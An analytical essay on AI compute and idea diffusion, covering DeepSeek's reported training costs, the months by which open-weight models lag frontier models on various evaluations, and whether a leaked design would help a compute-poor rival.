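By DeepSeek's count, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, the later stage that turns it into a useful assistant. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Pre-training on 2,048 chips would have taken 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's "less than two months".

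In a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reported a further 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, for R1-Zero (101,000 hours), the preparation of training examples (5,000) and R1's own reinforcement learning (41,000). These figures are also consistent: 512 chips running for 198 hours make 101,000 chip-hours, and 80 more hours make 41,000. The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3's base model, though people often quote it as the price of R1. Including the reported cost of V3, the total is about $5.9 million.

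Both totals estimate what it would have cost to rent the chips for the successful runs. DeepSeek states that V3's total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster and any failed runs. R1's total omits DeepSeek's earlier trials of a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. V3's 5,000 hours of post-training don't include the hours spent on the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek transferred into V3.

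Nobody outside DeepSeek knows its full costs. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, more than six times the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run. In his essay on export controls, Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and put their price at about $1 billion. If those reports are right, V3's final run used about 4% of the chips. His estimate calls for some caution because he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls. The chips would also last for years and do other work besides training one model. Even so, the $5.6 million may be only a small part of the company's spending.

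Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that the FBI and two other US agencies claimed in September 2026 that DeepSeek had understated its training cost by training on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, the number of operations in V3's final run would stay the same, but part of the model's ability would have come from compute that other companies had paid for.

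The published cost is a fair estimate of what V3 would cost a laboratory that already had DeepSeek's recipe, data and engineers and made no mistakes. The earlier experiments may have cost much more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend far more on experiment compute than on final training runs. A rival that already knew which design worked might avoid much of that expense, but it would still need the 2.788 million chip-hours.

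### Ingenuity under scarcity, or the normal trend

One explanation of DeepSeek's success is that a shortage of chips led to its ideas. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was its problem and that money never had been. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found forms of attention that need less compute because they had less of it. Epoch AI finds this plausible. A laboratory short of chips has more reason to try a risky method that might save a great deal of compute, while a company whose training runs are many times larger loses more when an experiment fails.

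MLA fits this account well because it saves memory that a company with plenty of chips could buy instead. The work on communication between chips also fits well, since a laboratory with unrestricted H100s would have needed it less. Mixture of experts fits less well because it came from Google, a company with a lot of compute.

Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what people should have expected. By his account, the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train, seven to ten months before V3, and was still the better model in many tests. On those figures, V3 was at best on trend. Outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost, but DeepSeek's efficiency was also unremarkable in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, at only 2.3 times that of a group of small developers.

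Compared with Llama, by contrast, V3 looks ahead of the trend. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used 11.5 times less compute. Over five months, the sixfold yearly rate for the frontier implies only a 2.1-fold gain, and even Scher's 60-fold rate for catch-up implies 5.5-fold. But Llama is a weak baseline because Meta built it without a mixture of experts, a technique that was already public, so the gap partly reflects Llama's inefficient design. V3 was probably well ahead of other open-weight models, but had a much smaller lead, if any, over the methods that leading companies used privately.

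The obvious comparison for R1 is o1, which OpenAI had previewed a few months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1, assuming OpenAI built it from GPT-4o. If that guess is right, R1 took about a tenth of the compute. Better training methods had brought R1 close to o1 in reasoning. In DeepSeek's published results, R1 scored 65.9% against o1's 63.4% on a test of programming problems, and 71.5% against 75.7% on graduate-level science. But R1 still had much less factual knowledge, scoring 30.1% against 47.0% on SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts.

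Other companies could soon use DeepSeek's efficiency methods too. DeepSeek published GRPO and MLA in 2024, before V3 and R1 made them famous, and anyone could download the finished models. Epoch AI argues that richer companies can copy such methods as easily as poorer ones can, and notes that the richer ones still follow the academic literature. Josephson adds that V3's most valuable techniques work best at scale, so a company with ten times the compute might gain more from them than DeepSeek did. The leading companies don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how much they borrowed.

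DeepSeek also borrows ideas from others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits outside researchers with Muon, a training method that DeepSeek adopted for faster and more stable learning, and with an early form of the connections between the model's layers, which DeepSeek then stabilised. When ideas circulate this freely, efficiency can bring a laboratory with little compute near the frontier without giving it a lasting advantage over companies with more chips.

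### DeepSeek's answer was more compute

A year after V3, DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its model's knowledge of the world still lagged behind that of the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs". It planned to fix this by scaling up pre-training compute. This is unusually direct evidence of a compute limit, because a company proud of its efficiency had no obvious reason to overstate the problem. The explanation also fits R1's weak result on SimpleQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, V3.2 scored 25.1% against 37.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

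DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening. It blamed inefficient attention, weak performance on agent tasks and too little compute for post-training. New ideas might solve the attention problem, but more post-training compute requires chips. GRPO had made reinforcement learning more efficient, and DeepSeek then did much more of it. V3's post-training had used about 0.2% as many chip-hours as its pre-training. For R1 and the steps leading up to it, the figure was 5.5%, and for V3.2 it was more than 10%. DeepSeek saw performance improve steadily as it raised this budget and expected more compute to bring further gains.

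V3.2 also shows how a laboratory can trade compute at one stage for compute at another. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, Speciale, with fewer restrictions on the length of its reasoning. Speciale nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro's rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site (2,701 against 2,708), but it wrote an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, three and a half times Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek limited the length of answers in the official V3.2 to keep serving costs and delays down, and accepted lower scores as a result.

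More efficient attention eases this trade-off. In ordinary attention, the model compares every new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 uses a small, fast scoring step to select the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and applies full attention only to those. At a length of 128,000 tokens, this requires about a 64th of the comparisons, although the scoring step still has to cover the whole text. V4 also compresses the stored text. With a million tokens in memory, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for keys and values. This helps agents because long tasks fill their memory with tool results and earlier steps.

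With V4-Pro, DeepSeek also carried out the plan to scale up. The model used about three times V3's pre-training compute, mostly because DeepSeek more than doubled the training data. Changes in methods and data improved results even without extra compute. V4-Flash's base model took about a quarter less compute than V3's, yet it beat V3.2's base model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. DeepSeek had therefore kept improving its efficiency, but it still used more compute for its best model.

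DeepSeek's V4-Pro was a strong model but still trailed the leaders. DeepSeek put it about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, just short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On public agent benchmarks, DeepSeek found it level with the best open-weight models and slightly worse than the leading closed ones. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached its Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. These results come from DeepSeek's tests of its own model. Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report from earlier in 2026 that puts Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's overall, but gaps on particular tasks can be larger, as they were in V3.2's results.

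DeepSeek came remarkably close to the leading developers with little training compute. By the 6ND estimate, pre-training V4-Pro took about a quarter of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute alone decides who can build a capable model. But it doesn't show that design ideas alone are enough either, because these methods left DeepSeek months behind the leaders, short of knowledge and looking for more compute. Design advice would help such a laboratory only if it went beyond what DeepSeek has already published and what the laboratory's own researchers are likely to find next.

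## How quickly ideas reach rivals without help

A leaked design answer saves a rival only the time it would otherwise have needed to find the same idea. If the rival would have read the idea in a paper a month later, the leak saves it a month. That time is hard to estimate because companies rarely say where they got an idea, but past replications and measurements of how far developers lag behind the frontier give some evidence.

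### How ideas travel between developers

Ideas reach rivals fastest through publication. Once DeepSeek had described GRPO and MLA in papers, any laboratory could start work on them the same day. Open weights also spread ideas, because anyone who downloads a model can inspect its architecture, though the parameters don't show what data the developer used or which experiments failed.

According to Epoch AI, a company's unpublished ideas can still get out when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct methods from public information. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French company, while others leave universities with little compute for companies that have plenty.

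Fewer people move from American to Chinese laboratories than the best-known cases suggest. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, cites research showing that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Those who returned to China include Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent. Qian concludes that talent still flows from China to the United States. But a headcount is a poor measure of how many ideas move, because one well-placed person can take a laboratory's best methods to a rival.

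A rival can also learn from the mere news that a method works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after one man had done it. A laboratory can use the news to decide which of its limited experiments to run, even without any details of the method.

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

With GPT-3, the main idea was public from the start. OpenAI published a paper describing the language model on 28 May 2020. According to Epoch AI, Meta released OPT-175B, an open-weight model of the same size, 23 months later, on 2 May 2022. Hugging Face and the BigScience project released BLOOM-176B that July, 25 months after the paper. Both models used more training compute than GPT-3, with 4.3 × 10^23 operations for OPT-175B and 3.7 × 10^23 for BLOOM-176B, compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3.

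Other companies may have matched GPT-3 sooner without releasing their models. Even so, a lack of ideas can't explain much of a two-year delay, because the paper described the central idea, which was to train a familiar kind of network at a much larger scale. More likely causes are a shortage of compute or engineering skill, or reluctance to spend so much money on a copy.

Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed little about how it worked. Predicting protein shapes is a narrow task, however, so this may be weak evidence about general-purpose agents.

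OpenAI's o1 is a better guide because followers had to reproduce a new way of training a general model. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method and the model's raw reasoning secret, but the general direction was already known. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's earlier paper on rewarding a model for its reasoning process and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for work on reasoning. It adds that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, which means letting a model do more work on each answer. DeepSeek had also published GRPO, the algorithm it would use for R1.

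R1 came out in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. Several other laboratories also released reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Catching up fully took longer. Cloutier and colleagues scaled results on several benchmarks so that the best result of the period on each was 100, then averaged them for each model. R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on this measure. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after the o1 preview.

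OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper, yet an open model of the same size took 23 months to appear. R1 followed o1 in four months, even though OpenAI had kept o1's method private. Publication evidently did not determine how quickly rivals followed. By late 2024, several laboratories had the chips and staff to act on limited information, and training R1 took about 13 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

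In all three cases, followers had seen a finished system that worked. If safety researchers asked a predictor about a new kind of agent and never built it, rivals would have no working system to imitate, and finding the idea independently could take them much longer than four or seven months. But if the predictor's answer leaked, it could substitute for a demonstration, because a high probability from a trusted predictor would give rivals reason to believe the design works.

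### How evaluators measure frontier lag

Most measurements of frontier lag compare open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. To estimate the lag, an evaluator tests a follower's model, finds the earlier frontier model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. The result depends on which tests the evaluator chooses and how they define "about as well".

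Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. If the open model beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up.

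The 5% rule favours the follower, because a less certain score gives it a shorter lag. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By score alone, K2.6 had not caught up with a five-month-old model. But its confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could plausibly be as good as Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

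Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models need half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. In the current era, which they define by agents, the open model K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, whereas open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1. But GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, took six months to pass it. Whether the time has halved therefore depends on which closed model marks the start of the era. Three eras, each with its own benchmarks, are also too few to support a forecast.

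In tests of agents' cyberattack skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months. The institute had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new figure combines two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for technically skilled beginners to ones for experts, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

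The other kind is a simulated network that an agent must attack from start to finish. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyberattacks. So both models seem further behind on long tasks than on short ones, which matters for agents. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps.

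AISI also warned that the figures don't show how quickly followers would match the large jump in cyber capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three months later, a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave an early indication. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks that required turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, the strongest models achieved arbitrary code execution in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

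By October 2026, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks was GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The comparison uses a cyber version of the ECI, which Epoch AI built in June from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write working attacks.

### Why public benchmarks can flatter followers

The highest of these measurements comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results made it look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

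CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The probability that model i solves task j is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A strong result on hard tasks therefore shows more ability than the same result on easy ones. CAISI converts θ into a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

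The choice of tests explains much of the difference between two months and eight. On public tests, V4-Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 in graduate-level science (90% against 91% on GPQA Diamond) and beat it in mathematics (97% against 92%). It trailed Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which an agent rewrites a program in another language (44% against 60%), and on a restricted-access set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%).

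Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. On a public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

One reason for the difference is that developers can train their models for public tests. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can build training environments that closely resemble the tasks in a benchmark, which makes the model better at the benchmark but not necessarily at other work. Leading companies can do this too, but Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do it more aggressively. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, yet they still prefer Fable for their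 daily work.

Some public tests have also become too easy. When every strong model scores above 95% on a mathematics test, the scores can't show how far apart the models are. A follower would then look close to the leader even if nobody had trained a model for the test.

Only two of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's V4-Pro evaluation were held out from developers, so the evidence from private tests is thin. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda, and notes that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap while CAISI's results showed a widening one. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it chose them to get a particular result.

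| Measurement | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Many benchmarks (ECI) | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All fields | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
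| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Agent benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the lag for V4-Pro alone range from two months on benchmarks DeepSeek chose to five on AISI's separate cyber tasks and eight on CAISI's wider set. About six months is a reasonable middle estimate for the best open-weight models in 2026. The lag could be longer for agents doing long tasks unlike anything in their training.

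### What a lag can't show

A six-month lag could reflect a shortage of compute rather than the time ideas take to spread. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but learns every idea on the same day. It can match the leader's present model once its effective compute has grown tenfold. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, this would take 15 months with a fixed stock of chips. If the follower's compute also quadrupled every year, an assumption for this example, its effective compute would grow 24-fold a year and the wait would be about nine months. A shortage of compute alone could therefore produce a lag longer than any in the table.

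Real followers do better than the one in this example. Their disadvantage in training compute may be smaller than tenfold, or they may use their chips more efficiently than the leaders. They may also be copying the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, a claim that several Chinese laboratories reject. Distillation can pass on an ability without the idea behind it, since a model's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it. A follower that relies on distillation could therefore lag only slightly and still not know how to build the next model itself.

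The lag also understates how long an idea has existed, because evaluators count from the leader's release. A company settles on a design before training and may hold back the finished model. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A rival that obtained the design before training began would have had a head start of more than seven months over one that waited for the release.

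A leak on the day of release would help a rival much less. Epoch AI points out that a rival who understood a new model's methods immediately would still need to train its own, which might take three months. In that case, the leak could shorten a four-month lag by one month at most, and an eight-month lag by five. The actual reduction would depend on how much of the lag came from working out the method.

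### Reasons why diffusion may slow

The leading companies now have stronger reasons to keep their methods private, and they are making their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. Companies also obscure their models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that leads to an answer. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. A company could go further by limiting its strongest model to selected customers or not releasing it at all.

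Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by three to six months and that the lag could grow to nine. It gives no detailed method, and part of the expected increase comes from tighter limits on renting chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 at the time, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap therefore partly reflects the new tests, and it doesn't translate directly into months.

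Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be "actually widening". It adds that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. If those models start to produce many of the new ideas, a company could make discoveries faster than gossip and staff moves spread them, especially if few people inside the company need to know the details.

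Secrecy doesn't always slow rivals much. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A company that sells access to a model can't easily hide what the model can do, so rivals learn that its method works even if they can't see the method. But much of o1's general approach was already in published research, and an idea developed entirely inside one company might take longer to reproduce.

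Mertens and colleagues say ideas may diffuse more slowly than people assume, but their regression doesn't show by how much. If they are right, a leaked answer to a design question would save a rival more time than the replication of o1 suggests, provided the rival had the compute to use it.

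## Where compute limits a rival who knows what to build

A rival that already has the right design and believes in it doesn't have to search for one, but it still needs compute for three jobs: testing the design and adapting it to its own data and chips, doing the final training run, and running the finished agents. The same chips can often do all three, so a developer that is short of chips has to choose which job gets less compute.

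### What testing costs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and the generation of synthetic data. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), both much smaller than OpenAI, disclosed their spending in January 2026 as part of their stock market listings. They also spent far more on other research compute than on final runs.

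In a passage quoted on longform.social, Epoch AI points out that if developers spend most of their money on exploration, a competitor that learns what works could get the same results for a fraction of the cost. On OpenAI's figures, that fraction could be as low as a tenth. But this assumes that the rival needs no tests of its own. A rival that has $500 million and must spend half of it adapting the design has only $250 million left for the final run.

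MiniMax and Zhipu can read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, yet they still spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that borrowed ideas don't remove the cost of testing. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two companies may be looking for new ideas rather than checking old ones, and they don't have a design that they know will work. A rival with such a design would probably need fewer tests, but it would still need some. Gundlach and colleagues found that an improvement can help much less when combined with others than it does alone. And if the first results are disappointing, the rival has to work out whether the design is wrong or its own engineers made a mistake.

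A rival with plenty of chips may get through this stage very quickly. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. DeepSeek released R1 four months after that announcement. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic figure is a rumour about an internal result, while the DeepSeek figure is the time taken to release a finished product.

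### The final run and reinforcement learning

Knowing the design in advance does little to shorten the final training run. The rival could train a smaller model to save chip-hours, but that model would probably be weaker.

Reinforcement learning adds to the bill for agents, because it requires many attempts at each task. By the rule of thumb behind the 6ND formula, writing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, and learning from it takes about six more. Take a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters and attempts of 77,000 tokens, the average length for DeepSeek's experimental Speciale model. Each attempt then costs

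8 × 37 billion × 77,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^16 operations,

and a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1, costs about 3.6 × 10^17. A budget equal to a tenth of V3's pre-training would pay for about 900,000 groups. If each attempt were ten times as long, it would pay for only 90,000. The real numbers would be lower, because this estimate leaves out the extra work of attention over long texts and the time chips spend waiting for tools to respond.

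A rival with a tenth of the compute can give its agent only a tenth as much practice. A design idea could help if it let the agent learn from fewer attempts. If the rival learned only that long practice works, it would have to spend more on compute.

### Running many agents

The number of agents a developer can run also depends on its chips. Whitfill and Wu write the number of copies as

copies = A × K / c,

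where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is inference compute (the compute that runs finished models) and c is the compute that one copy needs. If two companies have the same design and one has ten times the inference compute, it can run ten times as many agents.

Better chips and software let everyone who can get them run more agent work on the same amount of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. The leaders are also buying more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses were, including salaries, for all of 2025.

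How much a shortage of chips limits a rival depends on what the rival wants the agents for. A company that hopes to sell agents to millions of customers, or to run thousands of agents on its own research, needs a lot of inference compute. A group that wants one capable agent to break into one network needs much less. A rival short of chips may therefore be unable to compete commercially but still have an agent that can do harm.

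### Whether ingenuity can offset a tenfold gap

In its April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. An improvement helps a compute-poor developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than its compute-rich rivals, and Epoch AI doubts that most improvements do.

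A laboratory with little compute could try to invent better methods faster than the leaders. But it has fewer chips for testing whether a method works at scale, and some ideas are more useful to whoever has the most compute. Epoch AI also notes that scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two companies might not have needed so many chips to make these discoveries. Epoch AI concedes this in a note, but still finds it telling that the discoveries came from companies with so much compute.

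The laboratory could also copy the leaders, but the leaders can copy too, and they move further ahead while the laboratory trains its model. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. That effect seems too small to offset a tenfold gap, although market value is a poor guide to what a company can build, and Epoch AI says the figures aren't directly comparable.

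Epoch AI is more optimistic about training on the outputs of the leaders' models, which it guesses could shrink the gap several-fold without closing it. It says its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out that a lab short of compute could catch up, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

The lag between followers and the frontier offers a rough check on Epoch AI's conclusion, and agrees with it. The earlier example assumed that compute quadruples every year, the current growth rate of Anthropic's spending on it, and that effective compute grows 24-fold. At that rate, a tenfold gap would put a follower about nine months behind. The best open-weight models are about six months behind, which corresponds to a fivefold gap. On these figures, followers with a tenth of the compute have made up about half of their disadvantage through copying and ingenuity. This estimate depends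 heavily on uncertain growth rates, and public benchmarks may make followers look better than they are.

A leaked design would have to be worth a tenfold increase in compute to offset the gap by itself, even if it helped only the rival. Amodei says companies find ideas that valuable only very occasionally.

### Thirty-six innovations on small budgets

The best evidence that ideas need little compute comes from Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute.

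Barnett found that even very strict limits would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations in the catalogue. One limit was the compute used to train GPT-2, and the other was hardware equal to eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original Transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Testing nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. To test one method of spreading training across many chips, researchers used a cluster about 30 times as fast as the hardware used for the DeepSeek-era 8-bit experiments in the catalogue.

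Barnett concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably have enough chips for the research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek's V3 to argue that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop language models from improving.

But the finding that half would survive combines older innovations that took little compute with newer ones that took far more. Barnett's table dates eight of the innovations to 2024. All eight took more than 2 × 10^21 operations, and their median was about 1.2 × 10^23, some 3,000 times what the Transformer took. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention method, MLA, took 1.6 × 10^23. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, Barnett calculates, a typical one in 2028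 would take about 10^24 operations and use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, because Barnett counted only those the papers reported. He says the true amount of compute was higher, possibly by a lot. Many papers also tested their idea only at small scale, leaving others to check whether it worked in larger models.

His table gives a rough idea of how much compute the reported experiments leave out. Those experiments, for all 36 innovations, add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3's final run. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research as for final runs. At the same ratio, DeepSeek's research for V3 alone would have taken about 3 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the total for the catalogue. Synthetic data and larger experiments would account for some of the difference, but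 failed tests are probably a large part.

Barnett's numbers are more useful for a rival that already has the right design, because it can skip most of the failed experiments. The compute it needs is closer to what it takes to repeat the successful experiments and run a check at larger scale, which a compute-poor laboratory can manage. However, Barnett's catalogue covers only pre-training, so it gives no figures for the reinforcement learning that agents need. Barnett suggests that experiments on later stages of training may have needed less compute in the past, but warns that this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

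Barnett also points out that with fewer chips, researchers could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so they may have used more compute in the past than they needed.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can economise in this way. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips.

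The table shows how σ, the elasticity of substitution, would affect a laboratory that gains research thinking, for instance from a design answer, but no compute. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula and assumes, for illustration, that research thinking and compute have equal weights.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
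| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Extra thinking could at most double the laboratory's research effort if σ is 0.5, but could increase it without limit if σ is 2.58.

The first of the two equations that Whitfill and Wu used to estimate σ is

ln(K / H) = σ ln(w / r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Compute per employee rose much faster than the price ratio, which gave the estimate of 2.58.

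The second version counts experiments near the size of a company's largest model, since small experiments may become less informative as models grow. This adds training compute to the equation:

ln(K / H) = σ ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) ln(T) + constant,

where T is the compute for training. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, or effectively zero.

A made-up example shows how the same history can lead to both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold, wages stay the same, and a company ends up with 380 times as much research compute per employee. It seems to have replaced staff with compute, and σ comes out at about 2.58. But suppose its largest model also takes 380 times as much compute as before. The company can then run only as many experiments per employee near the size of its largest model as it could before, and each one costs 38 times as much. If it didn't cut back on these experiments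 despite the higher cost, it presumably had no good substitute for them, so σ is close to zero.

Which of the two versions is right therefore depends on whether small experiments are enough. Whitfill and Wu say that the first version has better data. They also note that if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. If builders could predict large models from small ones, compute would constrain them less.

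The second estimate is especially weak because it assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute. T is then three times K, and it appears on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels out, the equation only tests whether companies had fewer staff for a given amount of training when staff were expensive relative to chips, which is very indirect evidence about experiments.

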